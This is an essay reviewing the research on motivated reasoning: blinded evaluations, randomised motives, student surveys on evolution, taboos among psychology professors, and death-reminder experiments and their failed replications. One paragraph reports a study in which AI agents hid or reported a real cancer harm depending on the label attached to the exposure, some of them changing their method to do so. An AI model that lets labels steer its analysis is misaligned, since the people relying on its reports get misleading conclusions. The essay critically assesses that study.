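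Researchers at Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project agree that failing to change one's mind doesn't show motivated reasoning. They look instead at whether the weight people give to evidence depends on their group's position. This is a better test than stubbornness, but Joan would still fail it if most of her group shared her view of the laboratory.

Studies designed to test his prediction about ability have also given it less support. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) compared people's final beliefs with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark. It found little evidence that analytic thinkers strayed further from the benchmark in a politically convenient direction, and consistent evidence that they ended up closer to it. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres) surveyed two American samples of 691 and 1,018 people about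 17 contentious scientific statements. Partisans disagreed very little on most of them, and basic science knowledge predicted people's answers more consistently than ideology did. These findings don't rule out the influence of nonpolitical wishes, such as the wish for an afterlife.

### Measuring what people want and what they expect

One method is to ask people separately how likely they think a claim is and how much they would like it to be true. Someone may support the death penalty because he thinks murderers deserve it, yet doubt that it deters anyone. If he judges a study that finds deterrence more favorably than other doubters do, his prior belief doesn't explain the difference.

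Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, used this idea in four studies with a total of 4,010 participants. Some participants judged the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew its results, and others judged the same study after seeing them. Since the blinded participants couldn't know whether they would like the outcome, their ratings show how good the methods looked to people with no reason to favour either side. The research also appears in Celniker's doctoral dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (2022), which lists separate measures of people's support for a policy and their belief that it works. In the last study, the corresponding measures were feelings about the parties and beliefs about partisan bias.

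Preferences and prior beliefs independently biased people's ratings. The effect of preferences matters here because it is reasonable to think worse of a study after seeing an improbable result. In the candle example, Joan gave the study a 4/7 chance of being informative before she knew the result. This fell to 2/7 once she learned that it reported harm, because a poor study was more likely than a good one to produce that result. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) likewise point out that it may be perfectly rational to discard information far from one's prior. So a gap between blinded and unblinded ratings doesn't prove motivation unless it still varies with people's preferences after researchers account for their prior beliefs.

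Some doubt remains even then, because nobody assigned these participants their preferences. People who like a policy may differ from those who dislike it in other ways, including how much they trust the researchers who study it. Questionnaires also measure priors imperfectly. If people who like a policy tend to think it works, and their answers don't fully capture how strongly they think so, some of the effect of their prior will appear in a statistical model as an effect of their preference. Still, Celniker and Ditto's evidence is much better than a simple comparison of Democrats with Republicans, since they at least measured priors, the main rival explanation.

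### Giving people a motive at random

If a researcher randomly gives some people a reason to want a conclusion and others no such reason, the two groups should have the same priors and the same trust in the source, on average. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that only this kind of test can succeed, but argues that nobody has yet run one cleanly. Economists have run similar tests since the 1990s by putting people on opposite sides of a mock legal dispute, and researchers have also randomly assigned a self-serving motive in an experiment on climate change.

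Little and Nunnari's method adds a check on when people acquire the motive. For a Bayesian, the order of evidence doesn't matter, because multiplying by 8 and then by 1/2 gives the same answer as multiplying in the reverse order. A motive can break this rule because people who know which conclusion they want while they are reading may pass over the evidence against it, and they can't easily recover that evidence later.

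In the first study, 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans read about six real state ballot propositions, including a 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the experimenters could truthfully name either two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants saw these names either before or after a short argument for or against the proposition, and said how likely they would be to vote for it.

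In one experiment, people showed familiar signs of bias. They rated an argument that matched their initial view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and their own party's endorsement moved them more than twice as much as a favourable argument did. But someone who sincerely thinks that his party backs better policies would learn a lot from an endorsement. If loyalty had distorted people's reading of the arguments, the endorsement should have had more effect when it came before them. It didn't, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial difference.

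The second study left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Some knew their side before they read four pieces of information, and others learned it afterwards. In the group that learned afterwards, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for the proposition. In the group that knew from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. The effect of knowing their side first was smaller, but still significant, when participants had a financial incentive to predict how other people would vote.

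The extra five points or so are good evidence that having a side changes how people take in information, because everyone eventually had the same information and the same task. It is less clear that wanting something to be true caused this. A person preparing a speech has a practical reason to look for usable points and may spend less time on the others. Little and Nunnari found that beliefs began to shift while people were still reading, which accounted for about half the effect, but they had not planned that analysis in advance. The result of their planned memory test was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant.

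They suggest that motivated reasoning may be more common among people who argue about politics than among ordinary voters. The title of Kim's *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (2025), a report of two survey experiments, points in a similar direction. But a null result on ballot propositions doesn't tell us much about findings that threaten people's purpose or conscience, because few people are deeply troubled by issues like ranked-choice voting.

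Pennycook and colleagues tried to increase political motivation more directly by asking people in two experiments to judge arguments about climate change in a partisan way. This did not widen the gap between the parties among more sophisticated thinkers, who were if anything less polarised. The test is weaker than it looks, because people asked to judge as partisans may play the part without becoming more politically motivated.

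### Problems with a known right answer

Another approach is to use evidence simple enough that everyone should respond to it in the same way. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, asks people for their median guess on a factual question, the number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then get a message that the true answer is higher or lower than their guess, and judge whether the message comes from a reliable source. Because they consider both messages equally likely to be true, neither is evidence about the source's reliability. Bayesians would trust both equally whatever their priors, and so would people who give their priors too much weight or update too little in general.

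Little and Nunnari report that people in Thaler's experiments tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted. This is hard to explain as honest disagreement, though some participants may have given a rough guess instead of a true median, so that a welcome message really did seem more likely to them. A more serious limitation is that evidence about God or human origins never takes the form of a message that the answer is higher than one's guess.

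Lilley and Wheaton use more natural facts. According to Little and Nunnari's summary, they compare how much people change their beliefs when they read something as a fact and when they consider it as a hypothetical, where they have less reason to defend themselves. People changed their beliefs less in response to the real information, particularly when it was unfavourable. This fits motivated rejection, but people may also accept a hypothetical for the sake of argument while feeling free to doubt a real report. Someone who honestly doubted the report would then change their mind less too.

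Reasoning puzzles avoid the question of trust. In the Wason selection task, a person sees four cards and chooses which to turn over to test a rule, such as "everyone with this trait dies young". Each card describes one person, showing whether they have the trait on one side and whether they died young or lived long on the other. The visible sides read "has the trait", "lacks the trait", "died young" and "lived long". The right choices are "has the trait" and "lived long", because only those cards could show that the rule is false. Most people get this wrong, often by choosing "died young".

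In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), Dawson, Gilovich and Regan asked people to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. For some people, the rule implied their own early death or, in a second study, supported a threatening stereotype. These people chose the right cards far more often than people whose rule was harmless or agreeable. They had a reason to look for a counterexample, which is how to solve the task. This supports Ditto and Lopez's idea that people examine unwelcome claims more closely. It doesn't show that the participants then believed the rules less than they should have, because choosing the right cards is good reasoning. Priors may also have played a role, since people who think a rule is false have an honest reason to look for exceptions.

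Researchers can rarely watch every step of a person's reasoning, but they can with AI systems. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents identical medical data and changed only the name of the exposure, which was COVID-19 vaccination, "exposure X" or alcohol. The data contained a real harmful effect on cancer, which an analyst could hide by adjusting for clinic visits and medication that came after the exposure. The agents reported harm most often for alcohol, which they had rated the most likely cause beforehand, and least often for vaccination. Some also changed their method when the label changed. This is harder to justify than reaching a different conclusion, because whether to adjust for later clinic visits doesn't depend on what the exposure is called. But Yang counts protecting a prior belief as a motive, and measured the agents' beliefs but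 not their preferences. The experiment therefore shows a prior belief affecting the choice of method, which can happen without any wish for a particular result.

### A checklist for the evidence

No single experiment described here satisfies every item below. One that omits the first two can still show that people resist a finding, but it will have trouble showing why. A convincing study of motivated rejection should:

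1. measure how likely people thought the claim was before they saw the evidence, and ask separately how much they wanted it to be true;
2. measure how far they trust the source, and which result they would have expected from it whatever the truth;
3. change the motive at random while keeping the evidence the same, or at least change only the study's conclusion and allow for people's priors;
4. establish how an unmotivated person would respond, for example with blinded ratings, a change of order or a problem with a known answer;
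5. measure whether people believe the finding, and not only whether they like it, would publish it or are willing to admit it in public;
6. use a motive of the kind in dispute, since wanting to win an argument may not affect people in the same way as fearing that life is pointless;
7. set out the main analysis in advance and include enough people for a null result to mean something.

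## Surveys of students and scientists who expect a finding to do harm

People who reject a finding because of what it would imply must expect it to have that implication, and researchers can ask them whether they do. Much of this research asks American undergraduates about evolution. The surveys can't meet most of the requirements on the checklist, because the researchers didn't assign the students their motives, but they show how common the expectation is and which of the people who hold it doubt the finding.

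### What students expect evolution to do to people

Brem, Ranney and Schindel (2003), in *Perceived Consequences of Evolution*, asked college students what accepting evolution would mean for purpose, selfishness, free will and race relations. On the whole, the students expected it to harm both individuals and society. Barnes, Dunlop and colleagues (2020) report in *Accepting Evolution Means You Can’t Believe in God* that 88% of these students thought accepting evolution made it harder for other people to "believe in a supreme being".

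Creationists can't account for all of the 88% who gave the pessimistic answer about God. About half of the students did not accept that evolution could occur without an intelligent designer. Even if all of those students gave that answer, roughly three-quarters of the other half, who did accept that it could, must have given it too. Evidently, many people don't reject a theory even though they expect it to undermine something that others value.

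Some of those students may not have minded the consequences they expected. An atheist who thinks evolution makes it harder to believe in God, for example, may be pleased about that. The questions about selfishness and race relations are better measures of whether students expect harm, because few people would welcome more selfishness or racism.

The expectation about race may also be wrong. UMass Amherst's press release *Disbelief in Human Evolution Linked to Greater Prejudice and Racism* reports that Americans who disbelieve in human evolution tend to be more prejudiced against Black people, immigrants and LGBTQ people. Psychologists at the university found a similar pattern in Eastern Europe, Israel and 25 Muslim countries. These correlations don't show that learning about evolution makes people more tolerant, but they are the opposite of what we would see if accepting evolution usually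 made people racist.

Students give milder answers when researchers ask about their own lives. *Impact of Evolutionary Theory on College Students' Outlook-On-Life*, a thesis based on 145 undergraduates, found that those who thought life had a supernatural origin expected slightly more difficulty finding purpose or maintaining hope and close relationships if they accepted evolution. Most students seemed unconcerned, but they also seemed not to have thought about it much. A few people can be very upset even when the average response is mild. Long (2010), in *Evolution and the End of a World*, followed 31 students through a required biology class and interviewed them. The class raised existential questions for some of the creationists.

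### Does evolution rule out God?

Barnes and colleagues asked 1,081 biology students at a university in the southwestern United States to list any religious ideas a person would have to reject in order to accept evolution. Forty-one per cent mentioned a literal reading of scripture, such as the story of Adam and Eve, and 48% wrote that the person would have to give up God or religion altogether. Religious and nonreligious students were about equally likely to write this (the correlation with religiosity was 0.03).

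Some of these students may have written "God" as shorthand for "God creating each species separately". So in a second survey, of 1,898 students, the researchers offered nine descriptions of how life developed and asked which came closest to the scientific view. The atheistic description said that all life evolved and no God ever played any role, and the agnostic one said that all life evolved and it is uncertain whether God was involved. Of the students, 56.5% chose the atheistic description and 30.5% the agnostic one, though only 19.5% held the atheistic view themselves.

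Barnes and colleagues think the majority is probably mistaken, because they hold that science can't address the supernatural. They acknowledge that a few biologists, including Richard Dawkins, disagree. The students may also have reasonably taken "the scientific view" to mean what most scientists think, and about three-quarters of American biologists do not believe in God.

Writing that evolution is atheistic was linked to lower acceptance of evolution among only some students. In the first survey, students rated their acceptance of evolution from 0 to 100, and the researchers fitted a statistical model that accounted for grades, subject, gender and ethnicity. For a biology major with top grades and no religion, the model predicts a score of 100 whether or not the student wrote that evolution is atheistic. For a very religious student with the same grades, it predicts 41 if she wrote this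 and 75 if she did not.

The second survey found a weaker relationship. Among 360 highly religious students, those who chose the atheistic description accepted evolution less than those who chose the agnostic one, but the standardised coefficients were small, from −0.14 to −0.18. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation between people. The students who chose the atheistic description also felt less comfortable in class (−0.19) and saw more conflict between evolution and their own religious beliefs (0.26).

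Motivated rejection would produce this pattern, since the students who doubt evolution most are those who think it rules out something they care about. But people with no wishes in the matter would produce it too, by reasoning consistently. Suppose a student is 90% sure that God exists and thinks evolution can be true only if God does not exist. She can't consistently give evolution more than a 10% chance. A classmate who reads evolution the same way but gives God a 5% chance can be up to 95% sure of evolution. The first student may have misunderstood what evolution implies, but given that misunderstanding, her doubt is consistent with her belief in God.

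Expecting the theory to make people selfish is different, because the effects of believing it, such as Darwin's loss of faith, are not evidence about where species came from. A link between expecting social harm and disbelieving the theory would therefore be harder to explain as honest inference. Questions about whether evolution is compatible with God are much less useful for detecting a motive.

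### Conflict as a predictor of acceptance

The same group later measured perceived conflict more thoroughly with a 20-item scale. They gave it to students in 26 biology courses in 11 states before they had studied evolution, and analysed the answers of 2,275 students who belonged to a religion. The items covered four possible sources of conflict: belief in God, other personal religious beliefs, the teachings of the student's religion, and the views of the student's religious community.

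Religiosity, denomination, understanding of evolution and demographic details together explained 20% of the variation in students' acceptance of human evolution. Adding the items on perceived conflict raised this to 48%. Perceived conflict with belief in God was the strongest single predictor, with a slope of −0.64, compared with −0.19 for religiosity and 0.18 for understanding. Religiosity was a weaker predictor among students who saw little conflict.

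The 48% figure probably exaggerates how much conflict explains. One item asks students how far they agree that their faith in God gets in the way of accepting human descent from apes. A student who finds human evolution easy to believe can hardly agree with that, so the item partly measures the disbelief it is supposed to predict. The items about teachings and community avoid this problem, since a student can accept evolution and still report that her church does not. Each of these two sets of items, on its own, raised the figure only from 20% to 25%.

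After the researchers controlled for the two personal kinds of conflict, the views of a student's community no longer predicted lower acceptance. This result fits poorly with Kahan's theory that people resist a finding mainly because accepting it would put them at odds with their group, but it doesn't refute it. People absorb many of their personal beliefs from their community, so controlling for those beliefs also removes much of the community's influence. Students who have moved away to university may also worry less about what their congregation thinks.

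### Psychology professors and taboo conclusions

Scientists know far more about the evidence in their field than undergraduates do, and they have colleagues who might condemn them for accepting an unwelcome result. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 41 professors to find out which conclusions were taboo. They then emailed 4,603 psychology faculty at 133 leading American universities, and 470 answered at least some of the questions. For each of ten conclusions, the professors rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true, how reluctant they would be to share their view at work, and how strongly scholars should be discouraged from testing it.

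| Conclusion | Average belief that it is true | Average wish to discourage research |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic differences explain at least 10% of the variance in race differences in intelligence test scores | 29 | 23 |
| Sexual coercion probably evolved because it gave some men an evolutionary advantage | 53 | 18 |
| Transgender identity is sometimes a product of social influence | 54 | 11 |
| Gender bias is not the most important reason why women are under-represented in science and engineering | 45 | 9 |
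| Biological sex is binary for the vast majority of people | 66 | 9 |
| Demographic diversity at work often leads to worse performance | 21 | 9 |
| Men and women differ psychologically because of evolution | 66 | 9 |
| Racial bias is not the most important reason for higher crime rates among Black Americans | 47 | 7 |
| The social sciences discriminate against conservatives | 52 | 6 |
| Academia discriminates against Black people | 59 | 6 |

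For each conclusion, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. Most had little desire to discourage research on any of the conclusions.

Groups that were more sceptical of a conclusion also tended to be keener to discourage research on it. Women were less convinced than men of most of the conclusions, and keener to discourage work on nearly all of them. Men's average belief in evolved psychological differences between the sexes, for example, was 75 and women's was 53, a gap of 0.88 standard deviations. Women also favoured discouraging this research more, by 0.41 standard deviations. Professors further to the left showed both tendencies too. The exception was the conclusion that Black academics face discrimination, which women and these professors were more inclined to believe.

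The professors don't seem to judge these conclusions false simply because they find them offensive. If they did, the same traits should predict both attitudes, and they don't. When Clark and colleagues considered gender, politics and age together, politics predicted belief in all ten conclusions but the wish to discourage research on only three, and none of those three results met their threshold for significance. Age predicted belief in only three conclusions but the wish to discourage research on seven, with younger professors keener to discourage it. The table shows similar mismatches. The professors found the claim about diversity at work the least plausible, but few wanted to stop people testing it. They were evenly split on whether sexual coercion evolved, yet that claim drew the second-strongest wish to discourage research.

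A professor could also want to discourage research because she thinks the conclusion is false. If she is confident that further studies will find nothing and that extremists will misuse them anyway, she will expect them to do only harm. In that case, her disbelief is part of the reason for her moral judgement.

Taboos can also change beliefs without biasing anyone's reasoning. For nine of the ten conclusions, professors who believed the claim were more reluctant to say so, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.50. Their colleagues will therefore hear from doubters more often than from believers, and may conclude that the field has rejected the claim. The exception was again discrimination against Black academics, where doubters were more reluctant to share their view (−0.56).

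Scientists have some reason to be careful about reporting controversial findings. *Prosocial Motives Underlie Scientific Censorship by Scientists*, a 2023 review, describes surveys of American, British and Canadian academics in which 9% to 25% of academics and 43% of PhD students supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who report such findings.

Only about one in ten of the invited professors replied to Clark and colleagues. The sample resembled the wider population in age, gender, politics and academic rank, but people who avoid these topics at work may also avoid surveys about them.

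### Different doubts about different sciences

If people reject findings because of specific implications, they should doubt the sciences that threaten their own commitments and accept the rest. People who know little about science, or dislike all of it, should doubt science more generally.

There is decent evidence that the predictors of rejection differ from one science to another. In *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science*, Lewandowsky, Gignac and Oberauer (2013) surveyed Americans and found that conservatism and support for free markets strongly predicted rejection of climate science. For vaccines, their effects were weaker and opposite. Supporters of free markets were less favourable to vaccination, while conservatives were more favourable once the researchers separated the two effects. *Genesis or Evolution of Gender Differences?* (2020)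 treats rejection of evolution as mostly religious. In *Not All Skepticism Is Equal*, Rutjens, Sutton and van der Lee (2018) likewise found that whether religion or politics predicts doubt depends on the science in question. Spirituality seems to matter most for vaccines, as Zarzeczna and Proulx's review suggested.

This counts against explaining all rejection of science by a general lack of education. It is weaker evidence that people reject findings because they feel threatened, since these studies mostly measured ideology and not what people expected a finding to do. A supporter of free markets may doubt climate change because he fears regulation, or because he gets his news from people who doubt it. In the second case he has been misinformed, and he need not have wanted climate change to be false.

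Some doubt does extend across subjects. In *Psychological Distance to Science as a Predictor of Science Skepticism Across Domains*, Većkalov, Zarzeczna and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly people feel that science is done by people unlike themselves, in distant places, with no use in the real world. In six studies with 1,630 participants, people who felt more distant from science were more sceptical in every area tested, even after allowing for established predictors. They were not obviously afraid of anything the findings implied, and feeling that science has nothing to do with you is close to the opposite of feeling threatened by it.

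### Which came first?

If people who expect evolution to make life pointless are also less likely to believe in it, the expectation may have caused the disbelief, as theories of motivated rejection propose. Or they may have rejected evolution first and then decided that its effects are bad. People seldom look for the good points of an idea they consider false, and if someone asks why they oppose it, its bad effects are a convenient reason to give.

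Religious teaching could also produce both beliefs. A preacher who condemns evolution often tells his congregation that it is false and that it corrupts the young. His listeners may believe both claims because they trust him, without either belief affecting the other. Controlling for how religious students are doesn't solve this problem, since two equally devout students may have heard very different sermons.

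Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, provides a rough test of what happens when the teaching changes. The church has no official position on evolution, but several of its leaders publicly condemned it in the twentieth century. *A longitudinal study of attitudes toward evolution among undergraduates* (Bradshaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) compared more than 14,000 students who took introductory biology there between 1986 and 1996 with students who took it between 2014 and 2016. The later students were considerably more accepting of evolution, and church authorities had by then become much less hostile to it.

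These students remained members of a conservative church, so accepting evolution did not require them to become less religious. Barnes and colleagues also found in their second survey that highly religious Latter-day Saints were less likely than comparable Protestants or Catholics to think that evolution is atheistic. But Bradshaw and colleagues point out that high schools had also begun to teach evolution better, and that many of the later students had parents who had studied at the university. The change in teaching may have made evolution seem less threatening, or it may only have meant that an authority no longer told students the theory was false.

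Interviews give some evidence about the order of events. Barnes and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Winslow and colleagues interviewed Christian biology majors in their final year. Many of those who had given up creationism said they had first thought evolution was atheistic, then decided it was compatible with Christianity, and only after that accepted it. But people tend to remember such changes as more orderly than they were, and a student already half persuaded by the fossils would have had good reason to look for a way to keep her faith. To find out whether the expectation itself makes a difference, researchers have to change it or increase the sense of threat. Some have tried to lower perceived conflict in classroom trials, and others have tried to increase threat with laboratory reminders of death.

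## Experiments that threaten meaning

Experimenters can ensure that the threat comes before the disbelief by making randomly chosen participants feel threatened, then asking all participants about the same scientific claim. They usually create the threat by reminding people of their own death, a method called *mortality salience*.

### Reminders of death and views of evolution

*Death and Science* (Tracy, Hart and Martens, 2011) reports five experiments of this kind with 1,674 people in the United States and Canada. Some participants wrote about their thoughts and feelings when imagining their own death, and the rest wrote about dental pain, an unpleasant topic unrelated to death. They then read a short passage by Richard Dawkins arguing for evolution, a passage by Michael Behe arguing for *intelligent design*, or both. Intelligent design is the idea that natural causes can't explain complex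 living things, so an intelligent being must have designed them. Neither passage mentioned religion. Participants rated each author's intelligence and knowledge, how much they agreed with him, and whether his theory was well supported and was the best explanation of life's origins.

Tracy and colleagues predicted that thinking about death would push people towards intelligent design, the theory that somebody intended human life. Psychology students rely on evolution in their studies, so the researchers expected that they, unlike others, might warm to intelligent design without turning against evolutionary theory.

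The table shows how the death reminder changed people's views, in standard deviations. A plus sign means a more favourable view.

| Study | Participants | Intelligent design | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 psychology students | +0.40 | no difference |
| 2 | 352 undergraduates from 179 universities | not significant | −0.24 |
| 3 | 832 American adults | not significant | −0.30 |
| 4, without the Sagan passage | about half of 269 psychology students | not significant | none reported |
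| 4, with the Sagan passage | the other half | −0.64 | not significant |
| 5 | 99 natural-science students | −0.35 (one-tailed) | +0.33 (one-tailed) |

The third study is the strongest because it controlled for writing style. In the first two, people might have been reacting to differences between Dawkins's and Behe's prose. For the third, Tracy and colleagues combined sentences from both men into a single passage and changed only the theory and the author it named. Each person read one version. The adults ranged in age from 18 to 75 and in education from high-school dropouts to people with postgraduate degrees, and education did not affect the result. An effect of 0.30 means that about 62% of the people who wrote about dental pain viewed evolution more favorably than the average person who wrote about death.

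Four of the six questions were about the author, and Dawkins is famous for attacking religion, so some people may have thought less of him but not of evolution. But in the second and third studies, the effect on views of evolution remained when Tracy and colleagues used only the two questions about the theory.

The effect's inconsistency across studies is more worrying. In the first study, the reminder changed views of intelligent design but not of evolution, while in the next two it changed views of evolution but not of intelligent design. Tracy and colleagues attribute this to the samples, since psychology students are more attached to evolution than the public is. That may be right, but it means that a change in either view counts as support for the hypothesis, which makes it easier to find support by chance.

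The effect was also no larger among Christians or very religious people. Tracy and colleagues think this supports their theory, because it suggests that intelligent design comforts people who don't turn to scripture. But it doesn't fit well with the surveys of biology students, in which seeing evolution as atheistic was associated with doubting it mainly among religious students. If people reject evolution because they would lose something by accepting it, those who think they would lose their belief in God should react most strongly.

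### Carl Sagan and the science students

In the fourth study, Tracy and colleagues tried to change what evolution seemed to imply. After the writing task, half of the students read a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan. If there is nothing in us but atoms, he asked, "does that make us less, or does that make matter more?" He argued that even if we are only matter, we can work out a purpose for ourselves and can find it in trying to understand life's natural origins.

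This part of the research bears most directly on motivated rejection, because the passage makes evolution look less bleak without changing the evidence for it. Among students who read it, the death reminder made intelligent design less appealing, by 0.64 standard deviations. Among those who didn't, views shifted toward intelligent design, but not significantly. The difference between the two responses was significant. A subsample of 104 students were contacted again several months later and asked how religious they were and how far they accepted evolution, and the difference did not depend on either.

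These results call for caution, partly because dividing 269 students into eight groups leaves fewer than 70 people in each comparison. The students who didn't read the Sagan passage read nothing in its place, so it is hard to know which feature of the passage mattered. Tracy and colleagues argue that two extra minutes of reading could not have reversed the effect, which seems fair. But they had introduced Sagan as one of the world's most famous scientists, and he may simply have reminded psychology students that they were on the side of science. Terror management theory predicts that people who have just thought about death will defend their own side, whether or not they have been told that a material world can have meaning. A passage in which Sagan defended evolution without mentioning purpose would have helped separate these explanations.

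One supporting analysis is also weaker than it looks. Tracy and colleagues say that, among students who read Sagan, the contrast between the two theories held when they used only the two questions about the theories. But the statistic they give (*F* = 2.69) corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.10, which is not significant by the usual standard. The drop in support for intelligent design did hold in this analysis.

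The fifth study recruited students from natural-science courses and a science library, who had taken a median of 11 university courses in biology, physics and chemistry. Death reminders made them more favorable toward evolution and more hostile to intelligent design. Each change on its own was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, but the contrast between the two theories just reached significance.

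Tracy and colleagues suggest that these students responded like Sagan's readers because they already found meaning in nature. They didn't measure whether the students did, and they acknowledge that the students may only have been defending a worldview they already accepted. In either case, thinking about their own deaths gave the students no new evidence about where species came from, so the effect, if it is real, is motivated reasoning that happened to favour the better-supported theory.

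### Do death reminders do anything?

All five experiments assume that a few minutes of writing about death makes people cling to their worldview. *Many Labs 4*, a project in which 21 American laboratories repeated a well-known 1994 experiment, tested that assumption on a much larger sample of more than 2,200 people. Participants imagined either their own death or something harmless, then compared the author of a pro-American essay with the author of an anti-American one. The death reminder should have increased their preference for the pro-American author.

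In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff say they chose this result because they expected it to replicate. They wanted to test whether expert advice makes replications more successful, so about half of the laboratories followed a procedure developed with help from several of the original authors, and the others designed their own from the published article. Neither group found the effect. In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues give the overall estimate as 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). Every effect that Tracy and colleagues found significant on a two-sided test is larger than the top of that interval.

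Defenders of the theory disputed the analysis. In 2020, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (one of the theory's founders) pointed out that the project's published plan had called for at least 40 people per condition in each laboratory. When they excluded the laboratories that fell short, they found a significant effect. The original researchers had also said that the effect might appear only in white, American-born participants who identified strongly with the United States.

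Hoogeveen and colleagues thought several of these choices were defensible, so they reanalysed the data under all 45 distinct combinations of exclusion rules. The data favoured no effect under most of them. Some of the strictest combinations left fewer than 300 people, a small sample for defending the effect.

Klein and colleagues don't rule out the effect. They collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election, and at least one of the original authors had said they would not run the study at such a time. Patriotism may also be unusually hard to measure during an American election, and views of evolution may be easier to measure then. The project therefore makes Tracy and colleagues' results less likely to be true, but it didn't test them.

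Most other replication attempts have also failed. Sætrevik and Sjåstad, in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, found no effect on patriotism in 101 Norwegians and then in 784 Americans. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) report more failures in *Not so terrifying after all?*. The most relevant failure concerns human uniqueness. In a 2001 experiment, people who had answered questions about their death gave higher ratings to an essay describing humans as distinct from animals. Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, repeated the experiment with 128 volunteers and found no sign of this effect.

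The older literature probably looks stronger than it is because journals prefer to publish positive results. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 64 results on a related prediction, that the effect of a death reminder depends on which social norm people have in mind. The average effect was 0.34. Corrections for selective publication and flexible analysis gave estimates from −0.36 to 0.15.

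One step in the theory has better support. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, collected data from 3,447 people in 22 laboratories and confirmed that experimenters can bring thoughts of death to mind. The next step, that thinking about death leads people to defend their worldview, is doubtful.

### Secular people and the comforts of science

Tracy and colleagues' account of the science students implies that people without religion can turn to science for meaning when they feel threatened. *Scientific faith* (Farias, Newheiser and colleagues, 2013) provides some support for this. Secular people expressed a stronger belief in science as the best way of knowing after thinking about their own death, but only 60 people took part.

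In *Meaning in Science as a Response to Existential Threat*, Zarzeczna and Preston (2025) ran a much larger version as a *registered report*, meaning a journal reviewed and accepted their plan before they collected data. They thought that death reminders would affect *spirituality of science*, the awe and sense of connection that some people get from scientific ideas, which they saw as closer to meaning than belief in science is. They measured it with statements such as "Science is a source of spirituality."

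The researchers recruited 798 nonreligious people in Britain and the United States and excluded those who had guessed the study's purpose or failed an attention check, leaving 697. People who wrote about death averaged 4.61 on the seven-point scale, compared with 4.52 for those who wrote about dental pain, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations (95% interval −0.07 to 0.22). In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about seven times as probable if writing about death had no effect as if it had one.

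Zarzeczna and Preston also predicted a larger effect in people who strongly believe in science. They tested this mainly by controlling for that belief, and again found no effect of the reminder. This doesn't quite test the prediction, because an effect limited to the strongest believers could disappear when averaged over all participants.

The researchers then read what participants had written. Only 35% of those who wrote about death described feeling anxious about it, while 29% said they weren't afraid. Others described sadness at leaving their families, mixed feelings, or no feelings at all. In the comparison group, 56% were anxious about dental pain, which was supposed to be the milder topic. This could explain why death reminders so often fail. It is also a problem for older experiments, since researchers have rarely analysed what participants wrote. But leaving out the people who weren't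 afraid of death raised the difference only to 0.10, which was still not significant.

Participants in this study didn't judge any scientific findings, so it can't show whether threatened people reject them. It makes the explanation of Tracy and colleagues' fifth study harder to believe. However, students in a science library may be more attached to science than the average nonreligious adult.

### Randomness, order and God

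In the experiments so far, the threat came from writing about death, not from the claim about evolution that participants judged. At best, these experiments can show that people who already need comfort judge harshly a theory that offers none. They can't show that anyone rejected evolution because reading about it made life feel pointless. The failed replications don't rule this out, because they also used a separate source of threat. A believer who thinks evolution rules out God may feel threatened every time the subject comes up, and writing about death may add nothing to that threat.

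*Deus or Darwin* (Rutjens, van der Pligt and van Harreveld, 2010) also used a general threat but varied the theories too, which gives some idea of what people were avoiding. Rutjens's doctoral thesis, *Start making sense* (2012), describes the experiment in detail. Each of 140 mostly secular undergraduates recalled an unpleasant event. Some recalled an event they had no control over, then gave three reasons why the future is uncontrollable. The others recalled an event they had controlled and argued that the future is controllable.

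Everyone then read about two of three theories and chose the one they thought better explained the origin of life on Earth. The first theory was Darwin's, which the experimenters described as largely a matter of chance. The second was intelligent design. The third was a version of evolution based on the work of the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris. It involves no designer, but evolution follows predictable paths and would produce a similar world if it ran again.

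Among students who had not lost control, 96% chose Darwin's theory over intelligent design and 95% chose it over orderly evolution. Loss of control made both alternatives more popular, although the result for intelligent design just missed statistical significance. When students chose between intelligent design and orderly evolution, loss of control made no difference. Rutjens concludes that people who feel a loss of control want order, and that they turn to God only if nothing else supplies it.

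The writing task should, if anything, have pushed the students toward the random theory, which helps his case. They had just argued that the future is uncontrollable, and so had rehearsed the idea that the world is random, yet they were less inclined to choose that theory.

The samples were very small, however. Only 58 students chose between Darwin and intelligent design. If they were split about evenly between the two conditions, 4% of the unthreatened group is one person, and only five or six people in the threatened group would have had to prefer intelligent design to produce the reported result. Just 38 students chose between intelligent design and orderly evolution, so the lack of a difference there is only weak evidence that the threat had no effect.

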